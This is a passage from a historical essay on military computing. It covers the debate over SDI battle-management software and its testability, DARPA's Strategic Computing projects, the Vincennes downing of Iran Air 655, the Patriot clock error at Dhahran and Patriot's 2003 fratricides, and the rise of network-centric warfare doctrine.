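Showing with 99 per cent confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 uses would take about 4,600 consecutive trials without a failure. At one trial a day, that is more than twelve years. If the system fails once and programmers correct the fault, the count starts again, because the earlier results belong to a different program. A government that would accept a failure rate of one in ten, with 90 per cent confidence, would need only 22 trials.

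A fast computer could run 4,600 simulated battles, and the SDIO hoped to test the software this way. Commander James Offutt, its deputy director for battle management, told Mohr that current programming techniques would probably not be reliable enough, but that the purpose of a research programme was to find better ones. He was convinced that computer simulation could provide realistic tests.

But the formula works only if the trials resemble the war, and nobody had the information needed to design such trials. The Office of Technology Assessment saw no way to collect real data on a mass launch, the effects of many nuclear explosions on sensors, or the countermeasures the Soviets would choose. Engineers had tested Safeguard, an American missile defence of the 1970s, against one or two missiles at a time.

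An error in the simulator also affects every simulated trial. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the simulator's designers left out something that would defeat the defence. The system would pass every trial with or without that omission, so after 4,600 passes, or even 4 million, the chance of failure in war would still be about 5 per cent.

Soviet planners would also look for an attack that the defence handled badly, so a weakness that appears in one simulated battle out of 10,000 could appear in the only real one. A factory inspector can draw conclusions about a batch of light bulbs by testing a random sample, but simulated battles don't support the same inference because the enemy would not choose its attack at random.

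In support of SDI, the conservative Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989) defended simulation as a way to test the software. It argued that a computer cannot tell a simulation from a real attack and will therefore treat every simulation as real. A computer will indeed respond in the same way to the same signals, but the test is realistic only if Soviet missiles would produce those signals, and nobody had ever recorded a Soviet attack.

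### The panel redesigns the defence

The rest of the panel, the Eastport Study Group, continued without Parnas under the computer scientist Danny Cohen and finished its report in December 1985. The group agreed with Parnas that the software would inevitably contain errors and that nobody could test the whole defence short of a war. It told the SDIO not to expect a "magic bullet", and did not think that artificial intelligence, automatic programming or program verification would be sufficient. Yet it concluded that engineers could, within several years, develop the technology needed to produce the software.

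The contractors the panel heard from had chosen sensors and weapons first and added battle management afterwards, treating it as less than 5 per cent of the cost. Some of their designs kept one central record of every object in space and coordinated every shot. The panel thought these designs needed software that was too complex to write and impossible to test properly. It recommended designing the software together with the rest of the defence, and paying for extra weapons if that made the software simpler.

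The panel's preferred design resembled an army's chain of command. A few neighbouring satellites would form a battle group, track the missiles near them and choose their own targets. Sensors within a group might exchange measurements every hundredth of a second, but the group would send only a summary upwards, perhaps once a second. Commanders would still control permission to fire. Two satellites might sometimes shoot at the same missile, but the panel's preliminary simulations suggested that this would require only about 20 per cent more shots in the boost phase than perfect coordination.

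The panel responded to the testing problem by arguing that if the groups were independent, engineers could test each one and add up the results. Military planners already reasoned this way about their own nuclear missiles. If a type of missile hit its target in 16 out of 20 tests, they expected about 80 hits from 100 missiles, because one missile's failure does not cause another's.

This works well against some kinds of failure. If 100 battle groups each have a 10 per cent chance of failing, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that 30 or more fail in the same battle is less than one in a million. But if they all run the same program, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the enemy has a decoy that fools it, there is a 10 per cent chance that they all fail together. The panel suggested having different companies build different groups, so that they would not repeat one another's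 errors. That would help with programming slips, but much less with ignorance that all the companies shared, such as not knowing what a new Soviet decoy looked like.

Giving up coordination would also do more harm in some parts of the battle than in others. The Office of Technology Assessment worked through an example with 2,000 warheads, 1,000 targets and 1,000 interceptors that never miss. One warhead is heading for each of 500 targets, and three for each of the other 500. If the defence picks warheads at random, it stops half of them, and about 312 targets survive. These are about 250 of the first 500 and about 62 of the others, which survive only if all three of their warheads are stopped. With a view of the whole attack, the defence can use 500 interceptors to save every target facing a single warhead and the remaining 500, at three per target, to save 166 more, for a total of 666.

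Coordination more than doubles the number of surviving targets when warheads are in mid-flight, whereas in the boost phase it saves only some ammunition. The panel recognised this and kept a similar form of coordination for the mid-flight phase. It acknowledged that this part of the software would be hard to test directly and that engineers would have to rely on simulation. Decentralisation therefore reduced the testing problem, but the problem remained in mid-flight, where coordination was most valuable.

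### The telephone network and the space shuttle

Some computer scientists thought the critics were passing off political opinions as technical findings. John McCarthy's computer files include a short *Statement on SDI*, dated 7 August 1985, which responds to press reports of the resignation. It uses "we" but lists no signatories, so it cannot show how many people agreed with McCarthy, or even that he wrote it.

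Its main argument is that no principle of computer science limits the reliability of software or rules out 10 million or 100 million correct lines of code. Some large projects had failed, but others had succeeded, and the writer cites AT&T's telephone switching software, which had close to 50 million lines, as a success. Success depended on a clear plan, good management, enough resources and "basic technical feasibility". The document ends with the writer's fear that colleagues had exaggerated the relevance of their expertise to support the campaign against SDI.

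A program does not need to be free of errors to be useful, as the telephone system showed. This rebuts Anthony Ralston, another computer scientist, who had told the magazine *Science* that nobody would be able to write anything like 10 million correct lines in the foreseeable future. Parnas's case, however, did not depend on the number of lines. The statement mentions mathematical methods and simulation for systems that are too dangerous to debug in the ordinary way, and notes that nobody had fully explored them. That is a reason for more research, but Parnas had given specific reasons to expect that neither method would be enough.

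The telephone network is also a poor precedent for a system that must work the first time. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that the network had become highly dependable only after long use and many changes. Telephone engineers could predict how many calls an exchange would receive at any hour, they had designed the signals themselves, and callers could dial again when a call failed.

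Safeguard was a closer precedent. It came at the end of a long line of air and missile defences that began with the gun directors of the Second World War. Each system usually differed from the previous one in only one or two major components, so its engineers could reuse what they knew. Even so, Safeguard's engineers discovered only by testing a prototype that they had prepared its software for the wrong set of faults. They had planned for such changes and corrected the problem in a few weeks. Safeguard also dealt with missiles only near the end of their flight. SDI would add the boost phase and then the long middle phase, for which no comparable software existed.

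Both sides could cite the space shuttle as evidence. Four of its computers ran identical software and voted on critical calculations, while a fifth ran a different program as a backup. Twenty minutes before an early launch, the backup failed to synchronise with the others, so a safeguard against software errors caused NASA to postpone the flight for a day. The Eastport Study Group replied that such delays became famous, but that the shuttle had never had an error in the code that was critical for ascent and descent. This was an achievement, and it supports the panel's view that engineers can keep errors out of the most important parts of a system. But NASA could postpone a launch, an option that a missile defence would not have during an attack.

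Frederick Brooks, who had written a well-known book on managing software projects, gave the defenders their most direct support. He told a Senate subcommittee that he saw no reason why engineers could not build the software with existing technology. Yet he also wrote that no invention in sight would make software dramatically more reliable. Two leading specialists with similar views of how hard software is therefore disagreed about whether anyone could build this system. No experiment could settle their disagreement, because the SDIO had not yet decided exactly what the system would be.

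### The verdict for Congress

Congress had asked the Office of Technology Assessment to analyse the software in particular. The agency heard both sides, and its advisory panel included Parnas and Charles Seitz, who had done much of the work of compiling the Eastport report. The agency took sole responsibility for the conclusions, which it published in May 1988.

The Office of Technology Assessment judged that there was a "significant probability" that the defence would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. It defined "significant" as large enough to take seriously, and a catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90 per cent of the expected performance, as when a defence designed to stop 10,000 warheads stops only 1,000. The agency gave no figure for the probability and called the 90 per cent threshold arbitrary. Its analysts had no finished design to examine, so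 they extrapolated from experience with other large systems. They added that the software might not even pass its more realistic peacetime tests, and that questions about its dependability might never be resolved.

The SDIO answered that the software problems were manageable and that it could test the system adequately. It pointed out that the armed forces had deployed other weapons without testing them as complete systems, including the Minuteman nuclear missile and Aegis, the Navy's ship-defence system. It also noted that neither superpower had ever tested its nuclear forces in a war. These precedents are real, but they show only that governments are willing to rely on partly tested weapons, not that the weapons will work.

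People soon disagreed about what the agency had concluded. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) accurately reported that the software "might fail the first and only time it would be used". The Heritage Foundation complained that the press had misread a statistician's term as a prediction of failure. The foundation was right that the agency had not predicted failure, but the agency's own definition of the term, written in ordinary words, was still alarming.

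The foundation's point about design was stronger. By 1989 the SDIO was considering Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for thousands of small interceptors in orbit, each with its own computer and almost no central guidance. Arguments about one gigantic program did not apply to this plan, but Parnas's argument about the enemy still did, because every interceptor would need software to recognise a Soviet missile, and the same error could occur in all of them.

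The agency's assessment supported Parnas's claim about trust much more than his other claim. The agency did not find that the software was impossible to build, but it agreed that people come to trust large programs by using them and that they could not come to trust this one that way. How much that mattered depended on what the defence was for. Adams traces part of the quarrel to different readings of Reagan's speech. Parnas took Reagan to mean the end of the nuclear threat, while Cohen thought that any progress towards a missile defence would be a major accomplishment. Even a defence that worked as designed might not end the nuclear threat, since one that stopped 99 per cent of 10,000 warheads would let 100 through.

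The SDIO had meanwhile settled on a more modest first phase for the 1990s, intended to make Soviet planners less certain that an attack would succeed. The agency estimated that it might stop anywhere from a few warheads to a modest fraction of them. Doubts about the software mattered less for this purpose, because Soviet planners still could not count on the system failing. The agency thought the risk of a software failure might seem acceptable because so little depended on the system. The United States would still have to keep its own missiles and the threat to use them, which Reagan had hoped to escape.

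## What the 1980s programmes delivered, and how Aegis and Patriot behaved in combat, 1988–2005

When the Office of Technology Assessment published its doubts about missile-defence software in May 1988, both sides of the debate still had to argue mostly from analogy, but better evidence was becoming available. The Navy had been using one of DARPA's battle management programs at Pearl Harbor for nearly two years, and Lockheed had just demonstrated a pilot's associate. In July an American cruiser with the Aegis air-defence system shot down an airliner.

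### Fleet planning at Pearl Harbor

DARPA split its battle management project into three parts: one for the headquarters of the Pacific Fleet, one for a ship in a carrier group, and one for the Army. According to the Good Science Project, engineers developing the headquarters version set up a test room at Pearl Harbor, near the operations centre, and fed it the same data the centre received. They isolated the room so that mistakes in it could not affect real ships. Navy officers tried the programs there and reported problems to the developers, who sent back improved versions.

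The first expert system arrived in June 1986 and soon helped the staff monitor ships across the Pacific. By 1987 the staff could finish some planning tasks in 90 minutes instead of 15 hours. The shipboard version went to sea in 1986 and served on a six-month tour, but it could not yet keep up with events. Many of its developers at Carnegie Mellon University had no security clearance, so they wrote the software using invented data. They gave the Navy a new version twice a year and relied on it to tell them whether the software worked.

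This was the most successful of Strategic Computing's applications, and letting the Pearl Harbor staff try the software at length where they worked probably mattered as much as the technology. Smith thought people come to trust a program through this kind of use. But the Navy's results measure time saved on staff work in peacetime. They don't show that the software could infer an enemy's intentions, as DARPA had proposed in 1983, because no enemy fleet ever tried to deceive it.

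### The pilot's associate and the land vehicle

The pilot's associate combined five expert systems, which planned the mission, checked the aircraft, assessed the situation, suggested tactics and communicated with the pilot. In March 1988 Lockheed demonstrated it in a cockpit simulation. It dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. The computing for 30 minutes of flight took 180 minutes, which was six times too slow to keep up with a real flight.

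DARPA was counting on faster computers, and the managers did not consider the project late. If computers doubled in speed every two years, they would make up a sixfold shortfall in speed in about five years. Other problems were harder to solve. Each expert system pursued its own goal, so the pilot sometimes received conflicting advice. Lockheed's engineers responded with a method for inferring what the pilot was trying to do. The software also could not recognise certain manoeuvres or accurately predict where the aircraft would end up after them.

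By about 1991 it was clear that the system would not reach a working cockpit. Two Air Force managers, Sheila Banks and Carl Lizza, wrote that year that researchers still lacked adequate methods for reasoning under uncertainty, modelling pilots, and verifying and validating such systems. The computer professionals had named much the same weaknesses, but the project exposed them in simulators, where they caused no deaths. Banks and Lizza thought the project had served its purpose by showing researchers what was missing.

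The autonomous land vehicle was one of the programme's biggest disappointments, at least in the short term. The Army saw no urgent need for it and did not help pay for its early development. Clinton Kelly, the DARPA manager who had helped define the three applications, asked experts in computer vision what they could achieve and by when. He thought their answers too cautious and added about 20 per cent. The experts objected, and the two sides compromised. Mark Stefik had warned in 1985 that the programme might suffer from overscheduling, and the way these targets were set is a clear example.

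DARPA never endorsed an overall verdict on the programme. It commissioned a history from Roland and Shiman but withdrew its support after a new office director decided that a favourable book would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use a critical one against it. Most of the programme's veterans believed it had made a historic contribution to computing.

### The Army's command computers

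In 1991 the Army was building five automated systems for its tactical headquarters, and AirLand Battle Management, the Army's part of the project, was not among them. *Tactical Automation on the Battlefield* (Townsend, 1991) describes the most advanced of the five, the Maneuver Control System, whose development went back to the 1960s. It stored reports from units, displayed them on digital maps and passed them between headquarters from corps down to battalion. A typical heavy division had 43 of its computers and 48 extra consoles.

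Townsend, an Army major, asked whether the Army had worked out how to use this equipment. Three corps already had it, but the manuals for divisions and brigades did not mention it. The manual for corps described the wider family of systems but gave little guidance on using them. New drafts contradicted one another, and sometimes themselves. One draft presented the system as a tool for the commander but later stated that automation must itself plan, direct, control and coordinate.

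The disagreement mattered because AirLand Battle depended on junior officers' initiative. General John Foss, a former head of the command that writes Army doctrine, feared that electronic devices would push the Army towards too much control. Townsend thought the system was no more dangerous to a commander's authority than a pocket calculator, as long as doctrine kept it in that role.

In the 1991 Gulf War the equipment failed for more ordinary reasons. It was bulky, needed a lot of power and could not operate on the move, so headquarters could not use it once the offensive began. VII Corps had received machines that the Army had already retired, and repair units had no spare parts for them. Some units in III Corps became so frustrated that they refused to use theirs. During the latest official trial, the system's main use had been sending faxes.

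The Army was writing doctrine for machines it had already bought. Townsend judged the doctrine adequate for such an immature system and compared the delay to the years armies had needed to learn to use tanks and helicopters. The comparison is fair, but it also supports van Creveld's view that advances in command come more from training, doctrine and organisation than from machines.

Other services also had trouble deciding what they wanted. GAO's *Mission-Critical Systems* (1992) reviewed earlier audits of 15 military systems and found poorly defined requirements in ten of them. One was the modernisation of NORAD's warning computers at Cheyenne Mountain, which was expected to finish eight years late and cost at least $600 million more than planned. GAO chose the cases from its own reports on software trouble, so the proportion is weak evidence about military software in general. The finding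 is consistent with Nancy Leveson's claim that dangerous software usually begins with bad requirements.

### DART and the Gulf build-up

A transport planning program called DART (Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool) did much better during the same war. According to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, US forces used it to plan the movement of up to 50,000 vehicles, people and items of cargo at a time. It accounted for starting points, destinations and routes, and resolved conflicts among them. Planners could produce a plan in hours that would have taken weeks with older methods.

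This saves so much work because one delay can change many other parts of the plan. Suppose a division needs 12 ships, and a port can unload three at once in two days, so unloading takes eight days. If a crane breaks and the port can handle only two ships at once, unloading takes 12 days. Every unit whose equipment is on a later ship must then fly out on a different day, which changes the schedule for aircraft, trucks and camps. A computer can recalculate the whole plan, so nobody has to work through each change by hand.

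Russell and Norvig also report DARPA's statement that DART alone more than repaid the agency's 30 years of investment in AI. This claim is harder to believe than the saving in planning time, because DARPA had an interest in justifying its spending and the textbook gives no calculation. Checking it would require an estimate of what the same build-up would have cost without DART.

Logistics suited a computer because planners could measure nearly everything that mattered. A ship has a known capacity, a port has a known number of berths, and everyone agrees that cargo should arrive on time. Planners could also spot a bad plan when trucks waited at an empty dock, and correct it. Iraq did little to interfere with the build-up, so DART did not have to allow for an enemy who studied its schedules. The computer professionals could accept this, since Smith had named inventories as a suitable subject.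 But DART contradicted the broader impression some of them gave, that AI had little to offer an army at war.

### The *Vincennes* and Iran Air 655

Aegis combines a ship's radar, computers and missiles so that the crew can follow many aircraft at once and fire on them quickly. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and military aircraft. The plane flew towards the ship and did not answer radio warnings. About seven minutes after takeoff, the *Vincennes* shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

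Investigators could check the crew's account against the ship's computer tapes. The comparison below draws on the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the Naval History and Heritage Command's later history *The Fog of War*, and the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*.

| | Evidence from radar and ship's tapes | What the crew reported or believed |
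|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing, and above 13,000 feet when the ship fired | Descending, after reaching about 11,000 feet |
| Speed | About 360 knots | 450 knots |
| Identification signal | A Mode III code, of the kind airliners use | A Mode II code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Course | Inside a 20-mile-wide air corridor, 3 or 4 miles from its centre | Unusually far from the centre for an airliner |

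The wrong identification probably came from a console setting. To query an aircraft, the operator placed an electronic window, called a range gate, over its position. The gate did not follow the aircraft automatically. The operator placed it over Bandar Abbas as the airliner took off, and may have picked up a reply from another aircraft there. He then announced an F-14. One officer suggested it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room disputed the identification.

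The wrong height and speed came from a reused track number. The computers gave each aircraft a number, and the airliner was at first 4474 on the *Vincennes* and 4131 on USS *Sides*, a nearby American warship. Aegis matched the two tracks as the same aircraft, kept 4131, and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet elsewhere. When Captain Will Rogers asked about 4474, his crew answered that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet.

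Investigators in 1988 could not explain the reports of a descent. Four crew members believed the aircraft was descending, but the investigators could not tell whether they had reached that belief independently. If three of them believed it only because they had heard the first say so, the captain had only one independent report.

Carlson, the captain of the *Sides*, correctly concluded that the aircraft was an airliner, because his radar showed a steady climb and he detected no signals typical of an F-14. He did not tell the *Vincennes*, because he assumed that its Aegis radar gave it a better picture than his own. This resembles automation bias, although Carlson deferred to what he imagined another ship's computer was showing.

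Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended Rogers. Rogers had learned of the aircraft less than five minutes before he had to decide, and he was also directing a gun battle, with one gun jammed and the ship heeling in a sharp turn. Crowe reviewed the mistakes and argued that correcting any one of them would probably not have changed the decision. For example, an attacker can use an airliner's code or fly in an air corridor, and a fighter at 13,000 feet can still attack.

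Examining the mistakes one at a time understates their combined effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that Rogers at first thought an attack as likely as not. A military code, a descent and a high speed are each three times as likely from an attacker as from an airliner, and the opposite readings are each three times as likely from an airliner. Three wrong reports then raise the odds of an attack to 27 to 1, a probability of 96 per cent. Correcting one report lowers the odds to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent, and a captain who considers both possible errors equally bad should still fire. Correcting all three lowers the odds to 1 to 27, or less than 4 per cent, and the same captain should hold fire.

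The sensor data were accurate and, according to Crowe, Aegis performed as designed. The immediate errors were therefore human, but the design had made some of them easy to make. The computer could reassign a number that the captain was still using, operators had to move the identification gate by hand, and the large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Crowe recommended adding this to the screens and separating crucial information from the rest. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the defense secretary promised changes to the displays and psychological testing of operators, and that nobody would be disciplined.

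Much of the fault thus lay in the specification of what the crew should see. The location also put Aegis at a disadvantage. Its long-range radar normally gives a crew extra time to think, but the crew loses most of that time when an aircraft takes off from a nearby airfield.

The *Vincennes* case supports Smith's warning that engineers can prove how a machine will respond to its operators without proving that the operators will have good reasons for what they do. It also undermines the reassurance officials took from NORAD's false alarms, when people with independent data corrected a faulty computer. On the *Vincennes*, the crew gave their captain the wrong information even though the computer had it right. Arguments for keeping people in charge have to account for this case as well.

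### Patriot's clock at Dhahran

Unlike the *Vincennes*, which had recorded everything, American Patriot batteries in the 1991 Gulf War recorded almost nothing. Patriot, an Army system that fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles, had no built-in recorder, and US commanders refused to attach portable ones because they feared these might shut the system down. On 25 February 1991 a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the way the computer kept time.

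When Patriot's radar detected something that might be a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time since the last detection to predict where it should be a moment later. The system then examined only a small region around that position, called a range gate. If the object appeared inside the gate, the computer treated it as a Scud and kept tracking it. An error in the measured time shifted the gate away from the missile.

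The error grew as follows:

1. The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. After one hour it had counted 36,000.
2. To get seconds, the computer multiplied the count by one tenth. In binary, one tenth has infinitely many digits, as one third does in decimals.
3. The computer could hold only 24 binary digits and dropped the rest. Its value for a tenth of a second was therefore too small by about 0.000000095 of a second.
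4. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3,600,000 tenths. Multiplying the tiny error by that number gives about 0.34 of a second.
5. GAO's figures assume a missile travelling about 2,000 metres in a second, so the gate was 687 metres out of place.

The computer needed only the difference between two times, but the error did not cancel when it subtracted one from the other. Robert Skeel, a computer scientist, explained in *SIAM News* in 1992 that programmers had put a more accurate conversion into only some parts of the software. The computer was therefore subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the gap between them widened with every hour of operation.

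| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by half its size, which happened after about 20 hours of running. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds.

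The Army had received a warning two weeks earlier. Israeli crews, who did use recorders, sent data on 11 February showing a 20 per cent shift after eight hours. Since the shift grew in proportion to time, it would reach 50 per cent after 20 hours. Army officials did not do this calculation, because they assumed that nobody ran a battery for so long. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they told users that "very long run times" could cause a shift, but did not say how long that was.

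The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) show that a tape was in Saudi Arabia by 24 February but nobody had installed it in the battery's computer. Both accounts can be true if the tape was in transit within the country between those dates.

Unlike the *Vincennes* case, this one began with an error in the program. The error would have been almost harmless in the war the designers expected. They had built Patriot to move around Europe, stay a few hours in each place and shoot down Soviet aircraft flying at up to twice the speed of sound. In Saudi Arabia, the batteries stayed in place to guard bases and cities against Scuds, which flew at about five times the speed of sound. The Army had not found out what this new task required of the program,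 and had never tested Patriot running continuously for so long.

A proof of correctness might have found the error, but only if someone had first specified how accurate the clock should be after 100 hours. If they had specified accuracy only over a 14-hour shift, the program would have passed, because the gate would have moved by only about a third of its size in that time. Smith's objection therefore applies even to a simple arithmetic error.

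The record supports Parnas more directly. He had argued that weapons software becomes reliable through use and correction, and the Army modified Patriot's software six times during the conflict. Engineers took five days to correct the clock error, and the Army took ten more to deliver the new software. Most of the delay therefore came from delivering a fix that already existed, as it had with DARPA's radar that lost four aircraft. The war lasted weeks, which left time to correct the software, but the correction came after 28 people had died.

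### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot returned to combat in the 2003 invasion of Iraq with better software and a new interceptor. The Defense Science Board (2005) reported that Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas Patriot was defending and that the batteries engaged all nine. Other sensors confirmed eight interceptions, and the board judged the ninth a probable success. None of the missiles caused any damage or loss of life among the coalition, which the board called "a substantial success".

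Anyone who dismissed computerised missile defence outright would not have predicted this achievement either. By the testing formula given earlier, nine successes in a row give 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 23 per cent, but only against similar missiles. *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) reports criticism from Victoria Samson, an analyst at the Center for Defense Information, who pointed out that Patriot had faced no Scuds, only slower missiles that were easier to hit. She added that it had not coped with low-flying cruise missiles. The board accepted that the ballistic missiles were relatively slow but thought that their short range made them a fairly demanding test.

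This success does not refute Parnas's argument about a single, unrehearsed battle. Patriot faced nine missiles in a month, and a war twelve years earlier had already exposed its faults.

Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot classified objects partly by how they flew and whether they answered an identification query. Its rules for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, were broad because programmers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide. The Tornado's flight path fitted those rules as it descended towards its airfield, and the battery fired.

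An answer to the coded query would have prevented the classification, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave the aircrew no warning. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew depended on a radio relay through another battery and could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area.

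The screen showed a missile coming straight at the battery, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms. The crew fired, killing both men in the Tornado. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, but waiting could have killed the crew if the missile had been real.

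In the second case, a battery fired at an aircraft that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. The American pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died (Arms Control Wonk, *Patriot Performance in Iraq*). In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

The Defense Science Board could not always establish the exact causes, but it identified three weaknesses. The identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled by the lack of determination to fix it. Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft shared information far less well than people assumed, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". And Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, which did not happen in Iraq.

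Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down two aircraft, a low error rate of about one per 20,500 flights. But Patriot had only nine enemy missiles to engage, so two of the 11 targets in the board's account were friendly. In a war with the same number of flights and 900 enemy missiles, the same error rate would have made two of 902 targets friendly. The same firing rule can therefore be reasonable in one war and dangerous in another, depending on how many friendly flights there are for each enemy missile.

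Most of the fault in the Tornado's case lay in the specification, because the classification rules covered missiles found anywhere in the world instead of the threat from Iraq. The missing identification signals made the data misleading, and the crew's training made it much less likely that anyone would question the result. Smith had described a similar gap between model and world. The case also supports the claim, which Ornstein, Smith and Suchman had made without much evidence, that people may come to depend on a machine they formally control.

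The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, along with better identification and better links to other systems. More oversight and control would help little without the other two changes. Unlike NORAD's officers, the Patriot crew had only their own screen to go by. Even with more control, they would still have seen an object classified as a missile, received no reply to the identification query, and had a minute to decide.

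## The promise of near-complete battlefield knowledge and its military critics, 1992–2009

By 2003, when a Patriot crew in Kuwait had only its own screen to rely on, American officers had spent a decade planning to link sensors, headquarters and weapons so that nobody would be so isolated. The plans grew out of the 1991 Gulf War. *An Information-Based Revolution in Military Affairs* (Davis, 1996) described that war as the prototype of a new kind, in which sensors watched targets almost continuously and guided precise weapons to them. Davis, a Marine major, expected computers to give commanders near-complete awareness and, at the limit, accurate predictions of the results of their decisions. He thought the "fog of war" was disorder caused by inadequate command systems.

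If Davis was right, engineers could eliminate the fog of war. But several of the causes Clausewitz listed, such as fear, exhaustion and an enemy who deceives, lie outside the command system. Davis's own service, the Marine Corps, also had doubts. A statement of its thinking published by the Marine Corps Association described the claims that technology would let commanders see and understand everything on a battlefield as "extraordinary".

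### Admiral Owens's system of systems

Admiral William Owens, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the fullest official case for near-complete battlefield knowledge. He sorted new military equipment into sensors, command systems and precise forces, and complained that the Pentagon bought each item separately and overlooked what they could do together.

An invented example shows why the combination matters. Suppose sensors find 80 per cent of an enemy's launchers, headquarters gets orders to the right unit in time for half of those, and weapons destroy 90 per cent of what they are aimed at. The force then destroys 36 per cent of the launchers. Perfect weapons would raise this to only 40 per cent, while getting orders out in time for 90 per cent of the launchers found would raise it to about 65 per cent. Owens also expected the sensors to show quickly what each strike had achieved,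 so that commanders could make a better decision about the next strike before the enemy had reacted to the last one.

Owens made the stronger version of the claim in his introduction to the essay collection *Dominant Battlespace Knowledge* (Libicki and Johnson, 1995), where he promised "near perfect" assignment of missions to forces and a growing American lead in understanding everything of military significance. *The Emerging U.S. System-of-Systems* (Owens, 1996), published four months later, left out both phrases. In both versions he conceded that nobody would ever understand a battlefield perfectly, and argued that a force only needs to have much less fog and friction than its opponent.

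The weak claim is plausible and a good reason to buy sensors and radios. An army needs the strong claim to be true if it gives up armour, reserves or numbers because it expects to know where the enemy is. Much of the later argument was about which claim the Pentagon was acting on.

Owens accepted that enemies would look for countermeasures and that any advantage would eventually erode, but he expected American forces to learn faster. Some critics said the system suited only open desert and an inept opponent. Owens replied that enemy forces might be harder to see in a city or a jungle, but that this was no reason to stop trying. His reply addresses whether to buy the sensors, but not how far a commander should rely on them in a city.

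### How a network was supposed to win

*Network Centric Warfare* (Cebrowski and Garstka, 1998) gave the idea its lasting name. Arthur Cebrowski, a Navy vice admiral, and John Garstka, a technical adviser to the Joint Staff, wanted the armed forces to see the network connecting ships, tanks and aircraft as the source of fighting power, rather than the individual ship, tank or aircraft. They borrowed the computer industry's rule of thumb that a network's value grows roughly as the square of the number of its members. Ten units can form 45 pairs, and 100 units can form 4,950. But the rule counts possible connections, and a connection is valuable only if the people at each end have useful information to share.

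The mechanism has two main parts. *An Emerging Military Response to the Information Age* defines *speed of command* as turning a better information position into action. *Self-synchronisation* means that scattered units that share the same picture organise themselves for an urgent task without waiting for orders. When a battalion crossed a river early, for example, the gunners would see its new position on their screens and shift their fire, and the fuel trucks would follow. If this worked, it would ease AirLand Battle's tension between initiative and synchronisation.

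Cebrowski and Garstka also expected fast, closely spaced blows to close off an enemy's options one after another. They compared this to "lock-out" in business, as when VHS videotape gained an early lead over Betamax and then drove it from the market. T. X. Hammes, a Marine colonel, objected in a reply to them. *War Isn't A Rational Business* summarised their prediction as total dominance over enemies who would have no choice but to submit, and noted how much they relied on business studies. The analogy is weakest on the question of submission, because a company losing money on videotape will eventually stop making it, while governments and insurgents have often kept fighting long after it made financial sense to stop.

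The idea soon had official backing. Cebrowski became the first director of the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation and reported directly to the defense secretary, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. A 2001 Pentagon report to Congress, which AFCEA also summarises, argued that networking improves information sharing, which improves awareness of the situation, and that this shared awareness makes units much more effective by letting them synchronise themselves and act faster.

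Each link in the chain is a claim about how people behave. Schrage (2001) questioned several of these claims in *War's Coming Digital Fog*, a review of Owens's book *Lifting the Fog of War*. In one of the first battles of the Gulf War, nearly everyone who needed a radio had one, and they all talked at once. It took hours to set up rules for who could speak to whom. Van Creveld had described the same search for certainty overloading headquarters in Vietnam. Schrage also noted that financial traders see nearly identical data, yet some buy what others are selling. The comparison is loose, because traders sometimes differ only in whether they need cash, but it supports his point that admirals and generals with identical screens may still disagree about what to do.

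In his most serious example, American fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in April 1994, killing all 26 people aboard, although an American radar aircraft was watching the same airspace. The helicopters' identification equipment apparently did not work, a pilot misidentified them, and the radar crew had seldom trained as a team. Better links between the aircraft might have helped with the first two problems, but the radar crew needed more training together.

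### Calculating an enemy's reactions

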